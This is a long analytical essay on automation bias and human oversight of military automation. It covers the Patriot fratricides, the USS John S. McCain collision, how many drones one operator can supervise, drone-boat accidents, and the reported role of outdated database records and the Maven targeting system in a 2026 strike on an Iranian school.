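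Operators in one Patriot battery already wondered whether targets were real, because missile tracks sometimes corresponded to nothing, according to an account quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database. The account is based on a television reporter's time with the battery.

### "Undisciplined automation"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army's research laboratory how Patriot crews had come to trust their system so completely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traced the problem to what he called "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without enough regard for the effect on human performance. This leaves the operator with whatever the computer cannot do. Patriot's developers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were,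 whether people could perform them or how to train them.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been in Safeguard's way, and in a nuclear war the United States would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Neither software upgrades nor crew training fully addressed this problem. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but its testers never checked whether they could. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army reduced crew experience and training. An Army board of inquiry later criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement.

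Hawley has some stake in this explanation, since he warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reached a similar view. It found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq, and called for more operator control.

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft. The fratricide share was that high largely because Iraq fired so few missiles. With 90 missile engagements and the same two mistakes, it would have been about 2 per cent.

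The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Too little trust could also have been dangerous, because a crew that doubted every alarm might have let a missile through.

### Why most alarms can be false

The Defense Science Board compared those nine missile engagements with about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, by coalition aircraft over 30 days. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

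Suppose the software detects every real missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for one on one flight in 2,000. Both rates are invented. The nine missiles produce nine true alarms, and the 41,000 flights produce 41,000 ÷ 2,000, or about 20, false ones. Only 9 of the 29 alarms are real, so any given alarm has a 31 per cent chance of being real.

A tester could truthfully report that this software classifies 99.95 per cent of friendly flights correctly. An operator who heard that figure would probably assume any alarm meant a real missile, even though more than two in three alarms would be false. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the software would have to make no more than one mistake in 41,000 friendly flights, about a twentieth of the assumed rate. The Board noted that some 60 Patriot units could observe friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could lead to fratricide.

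The same software's alarms would be far more trustworthy in a massed attack. If the enemy fired 900 missiles during those 41,000 flights, there would be 900 true alarms and still about 20 false ones, so 98 per cent of alarms would be real. The Board observed that crews would need largely automatic operation against heavy missile attacks. The crews had trained for that kind of war but were fighting one with very few missiles.

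### Why human review is not an independent check

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each recommendation, but its value depends on how many errors that person catches. Suppose, for illustration, that software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors lets 2 through, while one who catches 30 per cent lets 14 through. An official can therefore infer little about safety from the presence of a reviewer. The same applies to software that recommends ground targets, such as the Maven system, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

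How many of the software's errors an operator catches depends largely on whether she has evidence that the software did not use. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado checked the classification with an IFF query. But the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the features the software used to identify hostile missiles, so the crew's check repeated part of the software's analysis. A flight plan or a call to an air traffic controller would have given them new evidence.

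A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each independently catches 90 per cent of errors, an average of 0.2 of the 20 wrong recommendations will get past both, compared with 2 if the second reviewer approves whatever the first has approved.

Something like this happened before the F/A-18's loss. According to The Washington Post, the first battery reported a missile, the command centre designated the track as a missile, and seconds later a second battery reported one too. Each report made people at the other sites more confident. If interference among the radars caused the tracks, as Hawley's account suggests, the second battery's report added no independent evidence.

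Stricter review can also block correct recommendations. If a sceptical reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones, she blocks 49. In missile defence, each of those rejections could mean that nobody tries to stop an incoming missile.

### What experiments have measured

The largest experiment on this subject to use a military task recruited members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. The researchers partly hid some of the identifying features, and in the harder rounds they hid one completely.

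After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly chose whether to attribute the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's background in it (their knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. But the figures include switches to both correct and wrong advice,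 so they measure how much people relied on AI, and only indirectly how often they relied on it wrongly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers much less often. The rates are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text.

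The cadets also paid more attention to how the adviser was described. They switched their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and that their trust was better calibrated.

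A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference may be that the cadets held to their answers because they were better at recognising aircraft, whatever they understood about AI. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The earlier study also found that participants with better practice scores switched less. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

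Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ at this task. The cadet study weakens that argument, and applying the public's error rates to a trained crew would be a mistake.

The cadets also differed from an experienced crew. They looked at still pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and nobody would die if they were wrong. About half of the advice they received was wrong, whereas a crew usually works with a system that has been right for months. Earlier research found more automation bias under that condition. Unlike the cadets, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were under attack and firing in self-defence. For these reasons, real crews could rely on software more than the cadets did. They could also rely on it less because they know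 its faults, and the experiments do not show which is the case.

### Remedies and where they fail

A display can show how confident the software is in each classification. The cadets' behaviour suggests that trained people would use such information, but that they might also rely on it when it is misleading. In that experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, yet some cadets relied on it more because of its label.

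A confidence figure that was accurate in testing can also mislead. Suppose that developers test a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, and 91 of every 100 objects that it marks "missile, 91 per cent" are missiles. That reading is then about ten times as common for missiles as for aircraft. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,500 to one, so the chance that an object with the same reading was a missile would be about 10 in 4,600, or 0.2 per cent. A useful display would have to account for how rare missiles are in the current campaign, which somebody must estimate.

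Accurate explanations can also make operators more confident in a wrong classification. Before Patriot shot down the Tornado, it could have shown the battery's crew that the object was descending towards them, matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile and had not answered IFF. All of this was true and would have made the crew more certain that the object was a missile. They needed to know that a friendly jet with broken IFF, coming in to land, would look the same. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

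Training can teach crews about such alternatives. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration that states should train users of military AI to resist automation bias. Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching operators how reliable a system is, why it fails and when it is more likely to fail. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two fratricides to Patriot training and taught crews to question the software's classifications.

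But Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not lengthened the training substantially and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Tests of software upgrades continued to produce similar incidents, particularly when events did not go as planned. Simulators can prepare crews only for faults that somebody has thought of. If the curve in the nine-country study reflects cause and effect, a short course on AI might even do harm by moving people from knowing almost nothing to knowing just enough to be overconfident.

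Another approach is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the computer's. Romeo and Conti (2025), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question and independently verify the software's recommendations. In both aircraft experiments, participants had to give a first answer before they received advice, yet some still abandoned a correct answer that they could have checked by eye. The method also needs time, skill and separate evidence. A Patriot operator who sees only the computer's tracks has little basis for her own judgement, and in a massed attack she could not judge every missile herself.

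Commanders can also reduce how many errors reach the operator. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4 IFF, which had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier exercises, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, but the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

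If corridors had protected 90 per cent of flights in the invented example, false alarms would have fallen from about 20 to 2, and 9 of the 11 alarms would have been real. A damaged jet that could not keep to its corridor would not have been protected, and its pilot would still have depended on the crew's judgement.

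## Why people cannot always take control in time

An operator who rightly doubts her computer still needs time to act on that doubt. She has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it. Designers can time these steps and compare the total with the time available.

Suppose a ship's radar detects an unidentified aircraft 30 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres per second, and the crew must decide whether to fire by the time it is 10 kilometres away. The aircraft covers those 20 kilometres in 80 seconds. An operator might take 10 seconds to notice it and 25 to work out what it probably is. If the captain then takes 25 seconds to decide and the crew takes 5 to carry out the order, the whole process takes 65 seconds, leaving 15 to spare.

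If three such aircraft appear together, the same people need 195 seconds to assess them in sequence. They would finish with the second aircraft after 130 seconds, by which time it would have flown 32.5 kilometres and passed over the ship. With two more operators, the three could identify all the aircraft within 35 seconds, but the captain would still have to decide on them one at a time. He would make his first decision at 60 seconds and his second at 85, which is too late. For the original team to assess all three in sequence, the radar would have to detect them almost 59 kilometres away.

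The total time also varies from one occasion to the next. If diagnosis takes 45 seconds instead of 25, the crew misses the deadline even with a single aircraft. A test that reports only the average time would not reveal such delays.

People can run out of time diagnosing a fault even when the remedy is simple. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025) summarises the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of a 2023 accident in the Houston Ship Channel. When the crew moved steering control from one part of the bridge to another, the ship's rudder swung hard to port (left), against the pilot's orders. The chief officer pressed the usual transfer button several more times without success. After about a minute, the master used the emergency override and regained control of the rudder, but too late to avoid hitting a moored cargo ship.

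### The USS John S. McCain

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had more than three minutes to recover control of their ship, and none of its machinery had failed. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The destroyer's steering and engine controls were conventional automation, not AI.

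Sailors could steer the USS John S McCain from five stations, including two next to each other on the bridge, the helm and the lee helm. The helmsman usually steered and set the speed, but the lee helmsman could take over speed control in difficult waters. The procedure for transferring control depended on the mode, according to Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). In backup manual mode, which bypassed the steering computer, any station could take over steering without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it.

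The captain had ordered backup manual mode at 4:36 a.m. According to *Machine Failing*, he had grown used to the mode partly because he could not understand some of the system's automated functions during sea trials. The mode removed safeguards that the designers had built in, though it may have seemed the simpler choice.

At 5:19 a.m., the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, so he ordered the lee helmsman to take the throttles. The sailors used touchscreens that let them transfer each propeller's throttle separately. Professional Mariner quotes the NTSB's finding that at 5:20:39 the steering moved to the lee helm as well. The board concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken it by accident. According to Soule's summary of the report, both sailors involved said they had been transferring only the throttles.

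The helmsman had been holding the rudder a few degrees to the right to counter the current. When he lost the steering, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began turning left at about a quarter of a degree per second. At about 5:21 he reported a loss of steering, but nobody on the bridge realised that the station beside him now controlled it. This was mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which control mode a system is in or who is controlling it.

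The captain then ordered the ship to slow down, which should have given the crew more time. The two throttles were normally "ganged", or linked so that moving one moved both, but the transfer had unlinked them. When the lee helmsman pulled back the port throttle, only the port propeller slowed, towards 44 revolutions a minute, while the starboard one stayed at about 87. The extra thrust on the right pushed the ship further to the left and brought it into the tanker's path sooner.

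The mistake was hard for the lee helmsman to notice. He had come on temporary duty from a cruiser with a very different console, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, and he told investigators that he had not slept the night before. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the system's documentation did not mention the button for checking that the throttles were linked. Nobody else on the bridge was monitoring how he carried out his orders.

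Meanwhile, the crew transferred steering to an emergency station at the stern. The Diplomat (2017) counts five transfers of steering control in two minutes. In one of them, the stern station took over while it was set to 33 degrees left, and the rudder swung hard left. The Naval Safety Command writes that the sailor there did not know about the setting, whereas Singapore's investigators describe the movement as a steering test. The crew had turned the rudder to the right less than a minute before the tanker struck the ship, just before 5:24.

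That was about 200 seconds after control of the steering had moved away from the helmsman's wheel. He noticed something was wrong within about 20 seconds, but the crew spent most of the remaining time on the wrong problem. They believed the steering had failed, so they looked for another station that worked, when the helmsman could have taken control back at his own wheel.

The console also had a large red override button. According to NTSB findings reprinted in PassageMaker, pressing it when the steering first seemed to fail would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. Nobody pressed it; crew members thought it transferred steering control to the stern.

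The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. gCaptain notes that the Navy had used the system for years without a major incident, which is one argument for putting training first. A crew that had practised transferring control would probably have taken the steering back within seconds.

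However, the years without a major incident also depended on sailors working around the system. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touchscreen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, according to *Machine Failing*. The captain's preference for backup manual mode was a similar workaround, and it made the accidental transfer possible. Better training would have helped this crew recover, but the system also needs redesigning if sailors have to disable part of it before they can trust it.

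The captain could also have made the transfer earlier, in open water, where a mistake would have been an inconvenience. Instead, he made it with a tanker about 500 metres away, which left the crew little time to recover if something went wrong.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The McCain had 14 people on its bridge to run one ship. With autonomous vehicles, armed forces hope to have one person supervise several. The usual measure of how many is fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced in 2003. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, express it in this form:

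fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore the vehicle to its best performance. While one vehicle runs by itself, the operator can attend to the others. The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the vehicle she has just left.

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or 5. The operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four vehicles and returns to the first just as its neglect time ends, so she has no spare time. If she also has to diagnose faults and the interaction time rises to 35 seconds, fan-out is 60 ÷ 35 + 1, or about 2.7, so she can supervise only two vehicles.

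A fault in one vehicle is enough to overload her. Suppose one of the five needs 35 seconds of attention and the others still need 15 each. Each healthy vehicle then waits 35 + 45 = 80 seconds while she attends to the faulty one and the other three healthy ones, but it can run by itself for only 60 seconds.

Crandall and colleagues present the result as an upper bound. It assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent, meaning that none can do another's job and one vehicle's performance does not affect another's. Both times are averages. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction takes more effort as the number of vehicles grows, because the operator must remember more about what each one is doing. A fan-out calculated from single-vehicle trials may therefore be too high.

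The assumption that failures are independent is especially doubtful in war, because an enemy can cause several at once. If jamming leaves all five vehicles needing help at once and each takes 35 seconds, the last will wait 140 seconds before the operator starts on it. This can happen even when the operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates from trials with one robot that ten would occupy a shared operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they can wait.

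Experiments have produced very different values for fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. In *Plan or not* (2014), a study of a search-and-rescue task, fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan its own actions and 1.66 for one that could not. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, studied people directing simulated robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that those users' performance levelled off at about eight robots, but it found no such plateau in some of its own tasks. These figures cannot serve as a staffing rule for armed drones, because the tasks were different and a neglected robot put nobody in danger.

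Fan-out also measures how many vehicles a person can keep working well, not how many she can stop in time. A drone boat may work well until five seconds before it hits something. A supervisor who is giving another boat 15 seconds of attention will not notice in time to prevent the collision, even though the number of boats is within her calculated limit.

### Two accidents with drone boats

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop first reported the accident in *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A Navy spokesperson told the outlet that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command" but did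 not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

In August, Reuters described a second accident, from another test a few weeks after the first. A drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. An anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and the manufacturers declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one person's account.

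The public reports do not identify who was supervising the boats or what controls they had. But the capsizing shows that the person in danger may not be the operator. The captain of the support boat was beside a vessel that took commands from elsewhere. A remote operator would have had only a few seconds to notice that the engine had started, work out why and stop it. If a physical switch had cut power to the engine during towing, nobody would have needed to react.

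### What makes an override usable

Operators must be able to complete an override in the time left after someone notices the problem. The McCain's button was large, red and within reach, but it failed because the crew misunderstood what it did. A label such as "STEER FROM HERE" would have described its effect. Operators also need to see who has control. Each of the McCain's stations could have shown in large letters which station had the steering and whether the throttles were linked, and made a sound whenever either changed. The ship had alerts, but *Machine Failing* reports that the crew ignored them because the display was crowded and hard to interpret.

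Requiring the helmsman to approve every transfer would have prevented the accidental one. In an emergency, though, the same rule could leave control stuck at a station that was on fire or whose operator was unconscious. It might be better to require approval for routine transfers but let the crew take control without approval by pressing an emergency button, which would also announce the change at every station.

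The override must also leave the machine in a safe state. On the McCain, taking control at the stern moved the rudder to the position set at that station. Engineers can prevent this with a "bumpless transfer", in which the new station starts from the rudder's current position. Stopping a vehicle is safe only if nothing is about to run into it, as the stalled drone boat showed. An aircraft cannot stop, so its designers might have it climb and circle instead. Designers have to choose the safe state for each situation in advance, because the operator will not have time to work it out.

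Practice helps crews diagnose a problem faster, and diagnosis was the step that failed on the McCain. According to Soule, the ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to show they could transfer steering and engine control between bridge stations. In a useful drill, the crew would lose steering without warning at the end of a night watch and be timed on how long they took to regain it. They would have to practise on the consoles and software they actually use, because ProPublica found that both varied from ship to ship.

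After the collision, the Navy announced that it would replace its destroyers' touchscreen throttles with mechanical ones starting in summer 2020. The crews it surveyed had overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. With two physical levers, a helmsman can easily see and feel when thrust is unequal. The levers do not show who has the steering, so that problem needs a separate remedy.

### When no human could respond in time

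Some threats arrive too fast for people to use even a well-designed override. A ship that detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 600 metres per second, has 25 seconds before impact. The crew in the earlier example needed 65 seconds to assess one aircraft. If they had to approve each shot, the ship would in practice not fire, much as the Air Force's restrictions removed Patriot from the war in Iraq.

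In that situation, the case for automatic fire is strong if an attack is likely and friendly aircraft are elsewhere. The crew may have an hour to decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, which is enough to check flight schedules and test the identification equipment. But they also need time to switch it off. If a friendly jet turns back unexpectedly and will be in range in two minutes, the operator has to receive the warning and act on it within that time.

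Designers should check whether delays can be shortened before concluding that people are too slow. In the 80-second example, a better display might cut diagnosis from 25 seconds to 10, and clear orders agreed in advance might cut the captain's decision from 25 seconds to 10. The total would fall from 65 seconds to 35, giving the crew time to assess two aircraft instead of one. Nobody on the ship can change a deadline set by a missile's speed, but designers can speed up a slow display, and commanders can allow more time for approving ground targets when the deadline is their own.

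The consequences of a mistaken action matter as much as the time available. A drone boat that stops automatically for obstacles will sometimes stop for a wave, but this usually causes only a short delay, so automatic stopping can be worthwhile even with frequent false alarms. A battery that fires automatically at a misidentified aircraft may kill the people on board. Automatic fire therefore needs much stronger evidence that the software can distinguish friend from enemy in the conditions where the battery's crew will use it.

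## How outdated data passes through targeting software

Targeting software can make an old record look more certain than it is. People planning an attack on a building usually have time to check what it is, because it doesn't move, but they often check it against a record written years earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school that a US military database still listed as a military site.

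### How a site becomes a target

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main American decision support system for targeting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, it combines more than 150 data inputs and is used after the first intelligence reports and before the later stages of human review. Military Times lists satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals among the inputs. Maven uses them to classify possible targets, recommend weapons and assemble strike plans. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary signed a memo that made Maven an official programme and pushed every military service to adopt it by September.

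Maven also contains a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role differ. Military Times writes that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise documents while Maven suggests targets and helps staff rank them. No public account establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the school's record.

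In a hypothetical case, an analyst studies a satellite photograph in 2013 and enters a building in a database as "naval barracks". In 2026, targeting software combines that entry with a new map and puts a red symbol on the building. The screen shows the thirteen-year-old label in the same way as the day-old map. The software then ranks the building 40th out of 1,000 possible targets. The rank reflects how useful it would be to destroy a barracks, but a busy officer may take it as confirmation that the building is one.

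Next, the software recommends a weapon and estimates the danger to civilians. The estimate is low because the database contains no school there. A lawyer reads the file and correctly concludes that the law allows an attack on a barracks. The commander now sees a high target ranking, a low estimate of civilian deaths and a lawyer's approval. All three depend on the photograph from 2013, although they look like separate reasons for confidence.

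A list built from older records will contain more of these errors. If 1,000 records are accurate when analysts enter them, and 1 per cent of military sites pass into civilian use each year, about 10 records will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent).

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The Los Angeles Times reports that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds on a school day.

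Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports Airwars' count and the Iranian state media's toll of 168. But *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) gives 168 as the number of children killed and adds 14 teachers, for a total of 182.

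The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, although a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that its forces carried it out, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the defence secretary's advisers intended to withhold the full report until after the elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) noted that nobody had yet named the causes of the strike. Most of what is known about the targeting process therefore comes from anonymous officials.

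### The reported chain of errors

The first error was a failure to record that the school had been separated from the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website. Yet unnamed officials told the Los Angeles Times that the record that reached Maven still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

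The Los Angeles Times reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019, in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but the satellite images independently confirm that the record was out of date.

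Three anonymous sources told CNN that the targeting databases also carried warnings that information about some Iranian targets was years old and needed checking. A Greek summary of CNN's report, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), adds that a senior officer had to approve any such site before it could go on the strike list. Two of the sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Analysts had been updating mobile and more threatening targets first, and had not yet updated many fixed sites when the war began.

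In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes. They also said that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this.

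That expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's account. If the databases already marked the records as old, staff should not have needed Maven to do it. Perhaps only the people who built the strike list saw the warnings, and a site looked like any other target once a senior officer had approved it. The public accounts do not settle this, but it matters for the remedy, because the warning may have needed to stay visible for longer rather than be more prominent.

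Civilian-harm specialists might have caught the mistake. They map the civilians and protected buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon once assigned about 200 people to this work. Under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth it cut about 90 per cent of them, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts. Unnamed officials told the Los Angeles Times that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike, both because of the cuts and because of a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory.

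A review might still have missed the school. Wes Bryant, one of the few insiders to speak under his own name, worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. He told the Associated Press that the "no-strike list" of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, was known to be out of date. The cuts stopped the centre's work on updating it. A specialist who relied only on the list might have found nothing at the school's coordinates, but would have had a better chance of identifying the school from a recent photograph.

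A United Nations fact-finding mission, which concluded in September that the strike was probably a war crime, gives a partly different account. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports its finding that the school building was the intended point of impact, which means the missile did not stray from the base. The mission also found that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, planners had a more recent reason to attack than the old classification. Both accounts could be true if, for example, someone matched a report about a commander at the naval base to the outdated record, but no source has confirmed that this happened.

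### Human error, reliance on AI or pressure for speed

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He writes that the military would have selected a fixed site like this one long in advance, and that it mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. He argues that AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because it can compare satellite images closely and process far more public information than human analysts can. An unnamed official likewise told CNN that the layers of mistakes went back years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

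This explains why the record was wrong but not why nobody corrected it before the attack. Albergotti's article also appeared in March, before officials described the bypassed warnings and the staff's reliance on Maven. He may be right that software could have found the school, but somebody had to run the comparison. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have asked for it, but he reports that it is unclear whether anyone did.

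The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times give AI a larger role, listing overreliance on Maven among several causes. They say that the school's record went into Maven with other potential targets and that Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, had warned in general terms of "short-circuiting critical human review".

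Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the quality of the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract specifies.

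The denial may be correct, but it does not show that the system was well designed. Maven could have ranked a false record as its specification required. Similarly, the drone detector at the imaginary air base met its two-second requirement and still failed to protect the base.

After the strike, Palantir added checks that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. An anonymous person told the Los Angeles Times that the checks had already caught some anomalies. Such checks were therefore technically possible, at least with a few months' work, but they could also encourage the expectation that misled Centcom's staff. If the checks caught 80 per cent of the 96 outdated records in the earlier example, about 19 would remain. Staff would have more reason to trust those 19 because the software had checked them and not flagged them.

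The school's wrong classification came from a database, and no public account suggests that Maven misidentified the school as a military building from an image. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects therefore has little bearing on this dispute. Military Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that put that accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

The case against the commanders rests on the demand for speed. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026, Xinhua) reports that, according to CNN's sources, Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets before the war and for weeks after it began. If commanders did bypass the warnings, that was the clearest chance to stop the strike, because they had been told that the information needed checking. But the claim depends on three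 anonymous people, and any of them who worked on the list would have an interest in blaming the officers who hurried them, just as Palantir has an interest in blaming the data.

These explanations are compatible. The evidence for an outdated record is strong, and the size of the first day's attack makes the pressure for speed easy to believe. The evidence that staff relied too much on Maven is weaker, because it comes from a few unnamed officials and nobody has explained what the staff had been told about the software.

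### The dispute over Lavender

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza to identify people rather than buildings, raise a similar question about human review. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One reported source of error was a phone that had passed from a militant to someone else, which a reviewer is unlikely to discover in 20 seconds.

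The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But a database can also supply a wrong classification, as one did at Minab, and the analysts' reviews may have been inadequate to catch such errors. To find out, investigators would need records of how long reviewers spent on each name and what other evidence they consulted.

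### Making data age and warnings count

The databases at Minab evidently tracked the age of their records, because they produced warnings about it, but an old record apparently still became a recommended target. Designers could make classifications expire. After a set period, "naval barracks" would become "naval barracks in 2013, present use unknown", and the software would not rank the site for attack until an analyst had compared the record with a recent image.

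Planners also seem to have used different priorities for checking sites and for attacking them. Analysts reasonably updated records of launchers and aircraft first, because these posed the greatest threat. But the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list for the opening attack, and the Minab site became a first-day target although analysts had not yet updated its record. Software could prevent this mismatch by raising a site's priority for checking whenever its priority for attack rose.

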